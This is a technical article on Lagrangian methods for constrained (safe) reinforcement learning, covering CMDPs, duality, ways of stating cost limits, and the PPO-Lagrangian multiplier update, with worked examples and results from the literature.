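# Lagrangian methods for keeping reinforcement learning agents within safety limits

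## Rewards, costs and limits in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a running score. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measured harm or use of resources under a limit. Lagrangian methods are a popular way to meet both demands. They subtract a weighted penalty for the harm from the score, and most of them adjust the weight during training until the harm comes within the limit. The weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. Researchers have used these methods to keep simulated robots from overworking their motors and to reduce unsafe answers from language models.

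### Policy, return and cost

At each step, an agent receives a description of its situation (the state), takes an action, and gets back a number (the reward) along with the next state. For a simulated walking robot, the state might be the position and speed of every joint, the action the torque on each joint, and the reward the robot's forward speed. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. It assigns a probability to each action in each state, so the agent's choices can be random. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network.

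An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over an episode. Because the environment or the policy can be random, training aims to maximize the expected return, the average over many episodes, written $J_r(\pi)$ for a policy $\pi$. Many formulations also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the total finite when an episode has no end. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps ahead is weighted at about 37% of an immediate one.

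At each step, the agent receives a cost, separate from the reward, that measures whatever the designer wants to limit. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduces Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks from OpenAI. By default, Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to every step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or hitting a fragile object, and 0 to every other step. The paper's experiments add these costs without discounting, so the cost of an episode is the number of unsafe steps in it. The expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ is the average of that total, and the cost limit $d$ is the largest average the designer will allow.

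### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model of an agent with rewards alone is the Markov decision process: states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. With a single cost the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d .$$

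A policy that meets every limit is feasible, but it may still be useless. For example, a robot that applies no torque meets any torque limit but goes nowhere. The goal in a CMDP is to find the feasible policy with the highest return. A high return does not make up for a broken limit, so Ray and colleagues rank every trained agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, whatever their returns. In some environments, no policy can meet all the limits the designer has set.

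### The Lagrangian

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms maximise one number and have no slot for a side condition. The Lagrangian folds the side condition into the number:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda \, \bigl( J_c(\pi) - d \bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

This is the return minus the multiplier $\lambda$ times the amount by which cost exceeds its limit.

Minimising $L$ over $\lambda \ge 0$ for a fixed policy shows why this captures the limit. If the policy's cost is above $d$, the bracket is positive, and raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without bound. If the cost is below $d$, the bracket is negative and any positive $\lambda$ would raise $L$, so the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$, where $L$ equals the return. At a cost of exactly $d$, $L$ equals the return for every $\lambda$. The minimum is therefore minus infinity for an infeasible policy and the return for a feasible one,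 so a policy that maximises this minimum solves the CMDP.

Training works the other way round, because the inner problem is then a familiar one. Hold $\lambda$ still and look for the best policy. The term $\lambda d$ is a constant and drops out of the comparison, which leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward $r - \lambda c$ at each step. Write $g(\lambda)$ for the value of $L$ that the best policy reaches. This $g(\lambda)$ can never fall below the best feasible return, since a feasible policy has a Lagrangian at least as large as its return. Each $\lambda$ therefore gives a ceiling on what a feasible policy can earn, and the outer problem looks for the lowest ceiling:

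$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_{\pi} \; L(\pi, \lambda) .$$

In general, the lowest upper bound given by the Lagrangian may be higher than the best return achievable within the safety limits. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proved that the two values are equal for a broad class of policies. For neural networks, the result holds approximately, provided that the network is flexible enough. The paper also warns that this equality does not guarantee that the solution can always be found.

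At the solution, the multiplier and the limit satisfy a condition called complementary slackness, $\lambda^{*} (J_c(\pi^{*}) - d) = 0$, so either the cost equals the limit or the multiplier is zero. No penalty is needed if the best policy would have respected the limit anyway. When the limit binds, the multiplier is positive, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) interprets it as a price. It measures how much return the agent gives up for each unit of cost it has to avoid.

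### Two routes

Suppose an agent making a delivery can take one of two routes. The fast route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4. The slow route has a reward of 6 and a cost of 0. The limit on expected cost is 1.

An agent that always takes the fast route breaks the limit, while one that always takes the slow route stays within it and earns a return of 6. Because the limit applies to the average cost, the agent can also choose between the routes at random. If it takes the fast route with probability $p$, its expected return is $6 + 4p$ and its expected cost is $4p$. The limit requires $4p \le 1$, so the best choice is $p = 1/4$, which gives an expected cost of 1 and an expected return of 7, one more than the agent could earn within the limit by always taking the same route.

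The Lagrangian for this problem is

$$L(p, \lambda) = 6 + 4p - \lambda (4p - 1) = 6 + \lambda + 4p\,(1 - \lambda) .$$

The best policy depends on the sign of $1 - \lambda$. When $\lambda < 1$, the last term increases with $p$, so the best policy always goes fast. When $\lambda > 1$, the term decreases with $p$, so the best policy always goes slow. When $\lambda = 1$, the term is zero and every mixture scores the same.

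| $\lambda$ | Always fast | Always slow | Fast a quarter of the time | Highest value, $g(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The lowest value in the last column is 7, at $\lambda = 1$, which equals the best feasible return, as expected from the theorem. Complementary slackness also holds, since the multiplier is positive and the cost equals the limit. The multiplier also matches the return gained per unit of extra permitted cost. Raising the limit from 1 to 2 lets the agent go fast half the time, which increases the return from 7 to 8.

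With a limit of 5, the fast route is feasible, the limit does not bind, and the right multiplier is 0. If instead the limit stays at 1 and the slow route has a cost of 2, no policy is feasible, and $L$ keeps falling as $\lambda$ rises. A multiplier that keeps growing throughout training is often a sign that no policy can meet the limit.

The policy that solves the problem scores 7 in every row of the table and never has the highest score outright. Even at the correct multiplier, it only ties with the other mixtures, including the one that always goes fast and exceeds the limit by a factor of four. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the same point with another example. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.8, say, and otherwise on the right. Moving from left to right earns a point on the main reward but loses one on the reward that the constraint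 protects. The best feasible policy stays on the left three times in four and collects 0.4 on average, against 0.2 for always staying. No deterministic policy that meets the constraint can match it, yet there is always a deterministic policy that maximises the weighted sum of the two rewards. The post compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy earns the same against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

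The constrained problem and the problem with the multiplier fixed at its optimal value have the same optimal value, but they need not have the same optimal policies. A training run that reaches $\lambda = 1$ may still swing from one route to the other. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) therefore goes a little too far in saying that training with the optimal multiplier is equivalent to solving the constrained problem.

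### Why state a limit at all

Many designers take a simpler approach and train the agent on the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost, such as 0.5 or 3 times the cost. Ray and colleagues give two reasons against this.

One problem is that nobody can work out the right weight from a safety requirement before training. In the example of the two routes, limits of 1, 2 and 3 call for three different policies, but the correct multiplier is 1 for all of them. With a weight of 0.9 the agent always goes fast, and with 1.1 it always goes slow. The weight sets an exchange rate between reward and cost, which does not determine how much cost the agent will end up incurring.

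The other reason is that a fixed weight might produce a safe policy by the end of training but allow any amount of harm before then, which matters if the robot is learning in a real building. This argument supports stating a limit more than it supports Lagrangian methods. These methods typically start the multiplier at zero and raise it only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so early violations are part of how they work.

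Ray and colleagues also observe that safety requirements tend to saturate, meaning that reducing cost past some point no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A cost limit marks that point, whereas a fixed penalty keeps rewarding the agent for every further reduction, at the expense of task performance.

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) tested how hard it is to choose a weight. They trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%, and compared fixed weights with a multiplier that their algorithm adjusted during training. The table gives the torque each robot ended up using.

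| Robot | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 100$ | Adjusted $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 32.8% | 2.4% | 24.0% |
| Walker2d | 24.6% | 13.6% | 17.8% | 25.2% |
| Hopper | 31.5% | 15.7% | 14.3% | 26.0% |
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 28.5% | 30.5% | 24.3% |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 26.7% |
| Ant | 36.7% | 16.6% | 16.7% | 15.2% |

A weight of 0.1 kept four robots within the limit and left two over it, and no fixed weight worked for the Humanoid. At 0.1, the HalfCheetah met the limit but got a reward of about zero, while with the adjusted multiplier it got 1,547 and used slightly too much torque. The experiment is a weak test of fixed penalties, because the three non-zero weights (the third was 0.00001) were at least a thousand times apart, and a patient designer would have tried values in between. The adjusted multiplier also left three of the six robots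 slightly over the limit. On Walker2d, the agent met the limit even with no penalty, and with the adjusted multiplier it got less than a fifth of the reward.

Spoor and colleagues searched much more finely, training agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on eight tasks, ten times each, for a total of 2,000 training runs. The weight at which cost crossed the limit varied with both the task and the limit. When they trained agents with the weight they had picked for each limit from this sweep, average cost still exceeded the limit in seven of sixteen combinations of task and limit. On one navigation task, average cost was much lower than it needed to be, under 5 with a limit of 25. The two automatic update rules in the same experiments made the sweep unnecessary, but average cost still exceeded the limit in four cases with one rule and seven with the other.

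Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, extend the case to deep learning in general. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude. None of the weights brought the average within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of the same 20 values did when used as step sizes for adjusting a multiplier. They concede that a finer sweep would probably find a fixed weight that works. They argue that choosing a poor step size gives a worse solution to the intended problem, while choosing a poor weight changes the problem being solved.

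They also give an example in which no fixed weight works. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ below some limit between 0 and 1. With a weight below 1 on the sine, the minimum lies at $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit. With a weight above 1, it lies at 0, which is far more cautious than the limit requires. At exactly 1, the two ends tie. This resembles the example of the two routes but is worse, because the right answer lies strictly between the ends and so is not among the tied solutions. In principle, reinforcement learning can avoid this, because an agent that can randomise between two policies can reach any average in between. The problem remains if the policy cannot randomise in the right way.

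Their remaining argument is about accountability, which may matter most outside a laboratory. Outsiders can check a stated limit, and anyone who relaxes it has to change a visible number. Lowering a penalty weight from 3 to 2 also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

Limits are not always the right tool. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no meaningful threshold, where a hard limit would be arbitrary. Ray and colleagues address the deeper objection that constraints just move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost function, which somebody still has to write and which is as dangerous as a reward when written badly. They answer that developers can learn costs from human judgments, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that a cost such as "do not physically strike a human" should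 carry over from one task to the next, unlike a reward for assembling widgets. The conjecture is plausible, but the objection still applies to any cost that misses part of the harm.

### Where the methods came from

Eitan Altman's 1999 book gave the CMDP its standard form. The model grew out of engineering problems, such as maximising a network's throughput while limiting delays and losses. Altman showed that when there are finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy needs no memory of the past, though it may have to randomise between actions. One can find such a policy by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. But the linear program requires the environment's transition probabilities and has a variable for every state-action pair, so it cannot be used for a robot with continuous joints and unknown physics.

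The next methods learned from experience instead of from a known model. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes*, combined the Lagrangian with an actor-critic method, in which an actor adjusts the policy and a critic estimates how well the policy is doing. Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite Time Analysis of Constrained Actor Critic and Constrained Natural Actor Critic Algorithms*, credit it as the first such algorithm for CMDPs. In this family of algorithms, the critic learns fastest, the actor more slowly, and the multiplier slowest. Borkar proved convergence only for lookup tables, which have a separate entry for every state. Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation for discounted cost constrained Markov decision processes*, replaced the table with an approximating function, which makes large problems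 manageable.

Tessler and colleagues brought the idea to deep neural networks in 2018 with reward constrained policy optimisation, the algorithm behind the last column of the torque table. It subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward at every step, so the critic learns the penalised value directly. It then adjusts $\lambda$ by checking the actual constraint on sampled episodes. Separating these two steps lets the algorithm handle limits on an average, such as mean torque, which a critic cannot easily learn. They proved that the algorithm converges to a feasible policy, assuming that training only to reduce the penalty never gets stuck at a policy that breaks the limit. The proof does not establish that the policy is the best feasible one. A year later Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration, and they combined the Lagrangian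 with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small.

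## Writing the limit

All of these algorithms take the cost and its limit as given. Somebody has to choose both before training, and that choice determines what a feasible policy may do. Safety Gym, by Ray and colleagues, reports costs at every step but does not set a limit or specify what form one should take.

### What counts as cost

The simplest cost is binary, like Safety Gym's default. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, show how to derive such a cost from any rule that one can check state by state. The total cost over an episode counts the violations, so it is zero exactly when the agent kept the rule throughout. This count is a more detailed training signal than a single pass or fail for the whole episode.

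A binary cost is the same however severe the violation is. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated robots to run under a speed limit, with a cost of 1 for each step above it, so going slightly too fast incurs the same cost as going at twice the limit. A graded cost can vary with severity, as in a pendulum task from *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), where the cost inside a danger zone depends on how close the pendulum is to a forbidden angle. But the designer must then decide how many near misses are as bad as one serious violation.

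When several things can go wrong, the designer also decides whether to count them together. Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object, plus an aggregate. Ray and colleagues set a single limit on an aggregate that is 1 on any step where something goes wrong. A robot that hits a vase while standing in a hazard zone therefore incurs a cost of 1, not 2, and a policy may reach the limit by hitting vases alone. Separate limits prevent that, but each needs its own multiplier.

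### The span of the sum

Sometimes the task determines the span and the limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, which must use less energy before the next charging station than its battery holds. In benchmarks, the span is usually an episode and the limit is a convention. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 for every robot and task, with episodes of 1,000 steps, so a robot may be unsafe on 2.5% of its steps. Tetteh and Fleming used the same two numbers seven years later, for speeding as well as for collisions. The limit means little without the episode length, because halving the length and keeping the limit would double the permitted rate of unsafe steps.

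Discounting makes it easy to set the limit on the wrong scale. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, point out that the limit has to be on the same scale as the cost it applies to, and that many tasks state it as an undiscounted episode total even though the usual theory discounts costs.

Suppose a robot incurs one unit of cost every 40 steps. Over a 1,000-step episode, the costs add up to 25. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted sum is about 2.5. This is the average cost per step, 1/40, times the sum of the discount weights, about 100. The exact figure ranges from about 2 to 3, depending on when the first cost occurs. A designer who wants to limit total cost to 25 per episode, but uses 25 as the limit on the discounted sum, therefore allows a cost on one step in four, or 250 per episode, which is ten times the intended limit.

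To convert an episode limit $d$ over $T$ steps into a discounted one, multiply the permitted cost per step by the sum of the weights:

$$d_\gamma = \frac{d}{T} \cdot \frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} .$$

For tasks with no end, the second factor becomes $1/(1-\gamma)$, the scaling that *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) uses. The conversion is accurate only if cost accrues evenly. A policy that obeys the rule for 500 steps and then breaks it on every remaining step has a plain cost of 500, but its discounted cost is about 0.65, well below the converted limit of 2.5.

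Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 narrows the gap, but it also loosens the error bound that some algorithms rely on when they estimate a new policy's cost from data that the old policy collected. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) shows that this bound grows to infinity as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so it gives no guarantee about undiscounted cost.

A Lagrangian method can avoid the worst of this problem by adjusting the multiplier using the undiscounted total costs of recent episodes, as some of Tetteh and Fleming's algorithms do. The multiplier then responds to the sum the designer cares about. However, the critic usually still discounts future costs, so the policy learns little about avoiding costs hundreds of steps ahead.

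### Five forms of limit

Let $C$ be the total cost of one episode, and suppose that a trained policy has a cost of 5 in 95% of episodes and 400 in the other 5%. Its mean cost is $0.95 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 400 = 24.75$. Whether it meets a limit of 25 depends on the form of the limit. The delivery agent from earlier has a fast route with reward 10 and cost 4 and a slow route with reward 6 and cost 0. The last column of the table gives the highest expected return it can achieve under each form when the limit is 1.

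| Form | Formula | The policy above, limit 25 | Best return on the two routes, limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$ | Met, at 24.75 | 7 |
| Chance constraint | $P(C > d) \le 0.05$ | Met, at exactly 5% | 6.2 |
| Conditional value at risk | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}(C) \le d$ | Broken, at 400 | 6.05 |
| Per-state limit | $\mathbb{E}[C \mid s_0 = s] \le d$ for every starting state $s$ | Depends on the starting states | 7 |
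| Almost-sure limit | $P(C \le d) = 1$ | Broken | 6 |

**Expected cost.** A limit on expected cost guarantees little about single episodes. If the mean is at most 25, it guarantees only that at most one episode in sixteen costs 400 or more. This form makes sense where harm adds up across episodes, as energy use and wear do, because the operator of a hundred robots cares about the total. It is also the easiest to train with. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute its popularity to expected cost having the same mathematical structure as expected return, so the two combine into one ordinary reward. However, the multiplier responds only to the mean. As Tetteh and Fleming note, two policies with the same mean cost produce the same violation, so a policy that costs 24.75 in every episode would get the same penalty as the one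 in the example.

A **chance constraint** caps the probability of a bad event, such as an episode's cost passing a threshold or the agent ever entering an unsafe state. It ignores how severe the event is, so it suits failures that are equally bad whatever their extent. If the bad episodes in the example cost 4,000 instead of 400, the policy would still satisfy the constraint, although its mean cost would be about 205. Belzner and Wirsing also specify the confidence with which the probability must hold, because an estimate from a finite number of episodes may be wrong.

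Chance constraints are hard to train against directly, and Wachi and colleagues report that most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. One approximation uses the fact that the probability of entering any unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps:

$$P(\text{any unsafe step}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}] .$$

Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps per episode to 0.05 therefore keeps the probability of an unsafe episode at or below 5%, but it may be far too cautious. If an episode that goes wrong typically contains 20 unsafe steps, the limit allows only one such episode in 400. At the customary limit of 25, the inequality guarantees nothing. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that a suitable constraint on the expectation can imply one on the probability but is not equivalent to it. The two are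 equivalent if the cost counts each failure once. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this for tasks in which a bad state is final, with an undiscounted cost of 1 for reaching one.

**Conditional value at risk.** CVaR, a measure from finance, is the mean cost of the worst cases. For the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\, du ,$$

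where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of episodes does not exceed. (Some papers write $1-\alpha$ for the same share.) Tetteh and Fleming estimate $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ by running 100 episodes and averaging the ten most costly. In the example, the worst 5% average 400, while the worst 10% average 202.5, because half of them cost only 5. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst case.

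An equivalent formula makes CVaR usable in training:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \min_{\nu} \Bigl( \nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(C - \nu,\, 0)\bigr] \Bigr) .$$

The algorithm learns the threshold $\nu$ along with the policy and penalises only the cost above it. For the example policy at $\alpha = 0.05$, any $\nu$ between 5 and 400 gives the correct CVaR of 400. A policy that keeps CVaR within $d$ also keeps the expected cost within $d$ and the chance of exceeding $d$ at or below $\alpha$. This is a strong argument for constraining CVaR when both the frequency and the size of bad episodes matter. However, CVaR estimates are noisy because they depend on rare episodes.

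**Per-state limit.** A constraint on expected cost also averages over starting states, so a policy can satisfy it while being dangerous from a few of them. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) applies the limit to each starting state separately. If the 400-cost episodes in the example all begin in one state, the policy breaks the limit there. If they are equally likely from every starting state, each state has a mean cost of 24.75 and the policy passes, even though these rare, costly episodes still occur.

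The paper states a theorem that, under convexity assumptions, per-state limits yield at least as much return as a single expected constraint. But when every starting state is feasible, they cannot yield more. By another theorem in the paper, any policy that meets the limit from each state then also meets it on average, so the expected constraint allows every policy that the per-state limits allow.

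*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) goes further and limits the expected future cost after every history the agent can reach, with a separate threshold for each state. At the depot, the agent can meet a limit of 1 by taking the fast route a quarter of the time. But once it is on that route, its expected future cost is 4, so a threshold of 1 there rules the route out.

**Almost-sure limit.** Here every episode must stay within the limit, apart from events of probability zero. Sootla and colleagues give the example of landing a plane, where succeeding with probability 0.99 may not be good enough. They enforce the limit by giving the agent a running balance, which starts at $d$ and falls with each cost. In the undiscounted case,

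$$z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t , \qquad z_0 = d ,$$

and a heavy penalty replaces the normal reward signal whenever the balance is negative. The agent has to see the balance because the right action depends on how much is left. When the researchers hid it in a double-pendulum task, the policy left much of its allowance unused and did worse at the task.

In the paper's Safety Gym tests, the limit was the average cost of an agent trained without a constraint. That agent already meets the limit if the limit applies only to expected cost. An almost-sure limit is harder to meet because it must hold in each episode with probability one, and even the paper's method exceeded it in a few episodes.

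The limit can also apply to each step instead of the total. Kushwaha and colleagues list robot torque, the distance between vehicles, drone altitude and drug doses as examples. Too much torque at a single step can permanently damage a robot, and using less torque later does not undo the damage.

Wachi and colleagues observe that almost-sure limits usually increase safety and reduce reward, and Sootla and colleagues concede that such limits can be too restrictive. On the two routes, the agent loses a seventh of its return when it moves from an expected to an almost-sure limit, though the loss varies greatly between tasks.

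### Limits that no policy can meet

The theory normally assumes that at least one feasible policy exists. Ma and colleagues use the example of a car braking for an obstacle to show how easily this assumption can fail. At a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop. If an episode starts with the car 30 metres from the obstacle, no policy can prevent a crash.

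A few such starts can spoil training for all the others. Suppose a crash is unavoidable in 5% of episodes and the designer limits crashes to 2%. The multiplier keeps rising, the penalty eventually outweighs the reward, and the agent becomes overly cautious even where it could have driven normally.

Using a separate multiplier for each state contains the damage better. In Ma and colleagues' method, a second neural network learns these multipliers. In theory, the multipliers grow without bound only for states from which no policy can meet the limit. The network can therefore also be used to identify these states, once the designer picks a value to treat as infinite. A large multiplier doesn't prove that no safe policy exists, because training may not have found one yet.

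It can also be unclear whether a whole task has a useful policy within the limit, as in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments on a navigation task with a limit of 25. They tried four kinds of stricter constraint, including limits on CVaR. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, but the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes stayed above about 130. On several running tasks, however, agents met the same limit with high returns.

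### Limits that conflict

Two limits that are each feasible alone can be impossible to satisfy together. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a treatment planner with a cap on drug doses and a bound on the risk of death. If a patient needs more than the cap to survive, the planner cannot satisfy both.

Suppose the fast route still has a collision cost of 4, and the slow route now has a battery cost of 4. If both limits are 2, the only feasible policy is to choose each route half the time. If both limits are 1, no policy is feasible, because the agent may take each route at most a quarter of the time and has no other route.

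Each limit has its own multiplier, $\lambda_1$ for collisions and $\lambda_2$ for battery use, so the fast route scores $10 - 4\lambda_1$ and the slow route $6 - 4\lambda_2$. The scores are equal when $\lambda_1 - \lambda_2 = 1$. With both limits set to 1, both multipliers rise forever while their difference stays near 1. If the multipliers have the same step size, the agent splits its trips evenly on average, and both costs are 2. If the step size for collisions is three times as large, the agent takes the fast route three-eighths of the time, for a collision cost of 1.5 and a battery cost of 2.5. Since the step sizes otherwise determine which harm gets priority, it is better for the designer to decide in advance which limit should be relaxed.

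### A limit of zero

For serious harms, zero seems the natural limit. Since costs cannot be negative, their mean can be zero only if an episode's cost is zero with probability 1. The expected, CVaR and almost-sure forms of the constraint are therefore equivalent at this limit.

A limit of zero hurts training, however, because cost can never be below it. The multiplier can therefore rise but never fall, so the penalty from early accidents is permanent. The 2019 proof that the Lagrangian's lowest upper bound equals the best feasible return also no longer applies, because it assumes that some policy keeps cost strictly below the limit.

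A binary cost makes the problem worse. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained several standard algorithms in Safety Gym with a limit of zero, and all of them still violated it after training had converged. They attribute this to the timing of the signal. The agent is penalized only after it has done something dangerous, so it needs continued accidents to learn from, and without them it would lose its knowledge of the danger.

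Their remedy is a graded warning called a safety index. For avoiding collisions it is

$$\phi = \sigma + x_{\min}^{\,n} - x^{n} - k \dot{x} ,$$

where $x$ is the distance to the obstacle, $x_{\min}$ the smallest safe distance, $\dot{x}$ the rate at which the distance changes, and $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$ positive constants that the designer tunes. The index is high when the robot is close to the obstacle or approaching it fast. The constraint requires each step either to lower the index by a set amount or to leave it at zero or below. A robot can break this constraint without hitting anything, so it continues to receive warnings after the accidents stop. The resulting policies reached zero violations in every environment tested. The method needs to observe distances and speeds, and its guarantee covers only starting states from which the robot can still avoid a collision.

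## Training with a penalty that adjusts itself

Once a designer has chosen a cost and a limit, the usual starting point for training is PPO-Lagrangian, the algorithm that Ray and colleagues made by combining PPO with the Lagrangian. It is an ordinary PPO training loop with a second critic and one extra number, the multiplier $\lambda$. Each pass through the loop has five steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and cost at every step.
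2. Use two critics, one for reward and one for cost, to estimate how each action compared with the policy's usual behaviour.
3. Combine the two estimates into one score, with weight $\lambda$ on the cost.
4. Use PPO to make high-scoring actions more likely, and retrain both critics on the new data.
5. Raise $\lambda$ if the mean cost of the episodes was above the limit, and lower it if the mean was below.

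### From episodes to one score

Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps for their two simpler robots, or 30 episodes of 1,000 steps each, which is a small sample for estimating a mean cost. The policy described earlier has a cost of 5 in 95% of episodes and 400 in the rest, so its true mean cost is 24.75. More than half of its 30-episode batches will contain at most one high-cost episode, giving a mean of about 18 or less. With two high-cost episodes, the mean is about 31. So with a limit of 25, $\lambda$ will fall after some batches and rise after others even if the policy stays the same.

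The second step turns the recorded rewards and costs into advantages. The reward critic $V_r$ is a network that predicts the discounted reward still to come from a given state. The simplest estimate of an action's reward advantage compares what happened with that prediction:

$$A_r(s_t, a_t) \approx r_t + \gamma V_r(s_{t+1}) - V_r(s_t) .$$

The cost advantage $A_c$ is the same expression with the cost $c_t$ and the cost critic $V_c$. A positive $A_c$ means the action led to more cost than usual. Most implementations average such estimates over several time spans to reduce noise.

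A single critic could predict the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$ directly, as in the algorithm by Tessler and colleagues, but its predictions go out of date whenever $\lambda$ changes. Because $\lambda$ may change rapidly, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) use separate critics for reward and cost in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. These stay valid when $\lambda$ changes, since $\lambda$ only affects how their predictions are weighted. With several costs, each gets its own critic, as in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

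The third step combines the advantages:

$$A = \frac{A_r - \lambda A_c}{1 + \lambda} .$$

The limit $d$ affects the policy only through $\lambda$.

Dividing by $1 + \lambda$ changes the size of the update but not the best policy for a given $\lambda$, since it scales every action's score by the same positive number. Stooke and colleagues found that without this division, a large $\lambda$ can cause excessively large changes to the policy's parameters, which destabilises learning. After the division, the weights on reward and cost add up to 1. They are equal at $\lambda = 1$, but at $\lambda = 99$ the reward has a weight of only 1%, so the agent learns little about its task until $\lambda$ falls.

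PPO then updates the policy. For each action in the batch, let $\rho$ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\bigr) ,$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the value that Spoor and colleagues used, there is nothing to gain from making a good action more than 20% likelier in one batch, or a bad action more than 20% less likely. This restraint applies to the penalty as much as to the reward. When $\lambda$ rises sharply, the policy can still only edge towards safer behaviour, batch by batch.

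### The multiplier's own update

The last step is one line of arithmetic, with step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{C} - d)\bigr) ,$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the mean episode cost in the batch. The rule comes straight from the Lagrangian. The outer problem is to minimise $L$ over $\lambda$, and the slope of $L$ in $\lambda$ is $-(J_c - d)$, so a step downhill on $L$ raises $\lambda$ whenever cost exceeds the limit. The maximum with zero is there because a negative multiplier would pay the agent for doing harm.

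Suppose $\lambda = 1$, the limit is 25, the mean cost is 40 and $\eta = 0.035$. The excess is 15, so $\lambda$ rises by $0.035 \times 15 = 0.525$ to 1.525. Now take an action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1. Before the update it scored $(2 - 1)/2 = 0.5$. Afterwards it scores

$$\frac{2 - 1.525}{1 + 1.525} \approx 0.19 .$$

PPO still raises the action's probability, but less strongly. If the next batch also has an average cost of 40, $\lambda$ reaches 2.05, the score falls just below zero, and PPO starts to lower the action's probability.

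Implementations differ in the order of their updates, which the formula doesn't show. *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to the open-source safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, describes updating $\lambda$ after the policy. The library's PPO-Lagrangian code updates $\lambda$ first, so the new penalty applies to the batch that triggered it. In the example, the action would score 0.19 immediately instead of one batch later.

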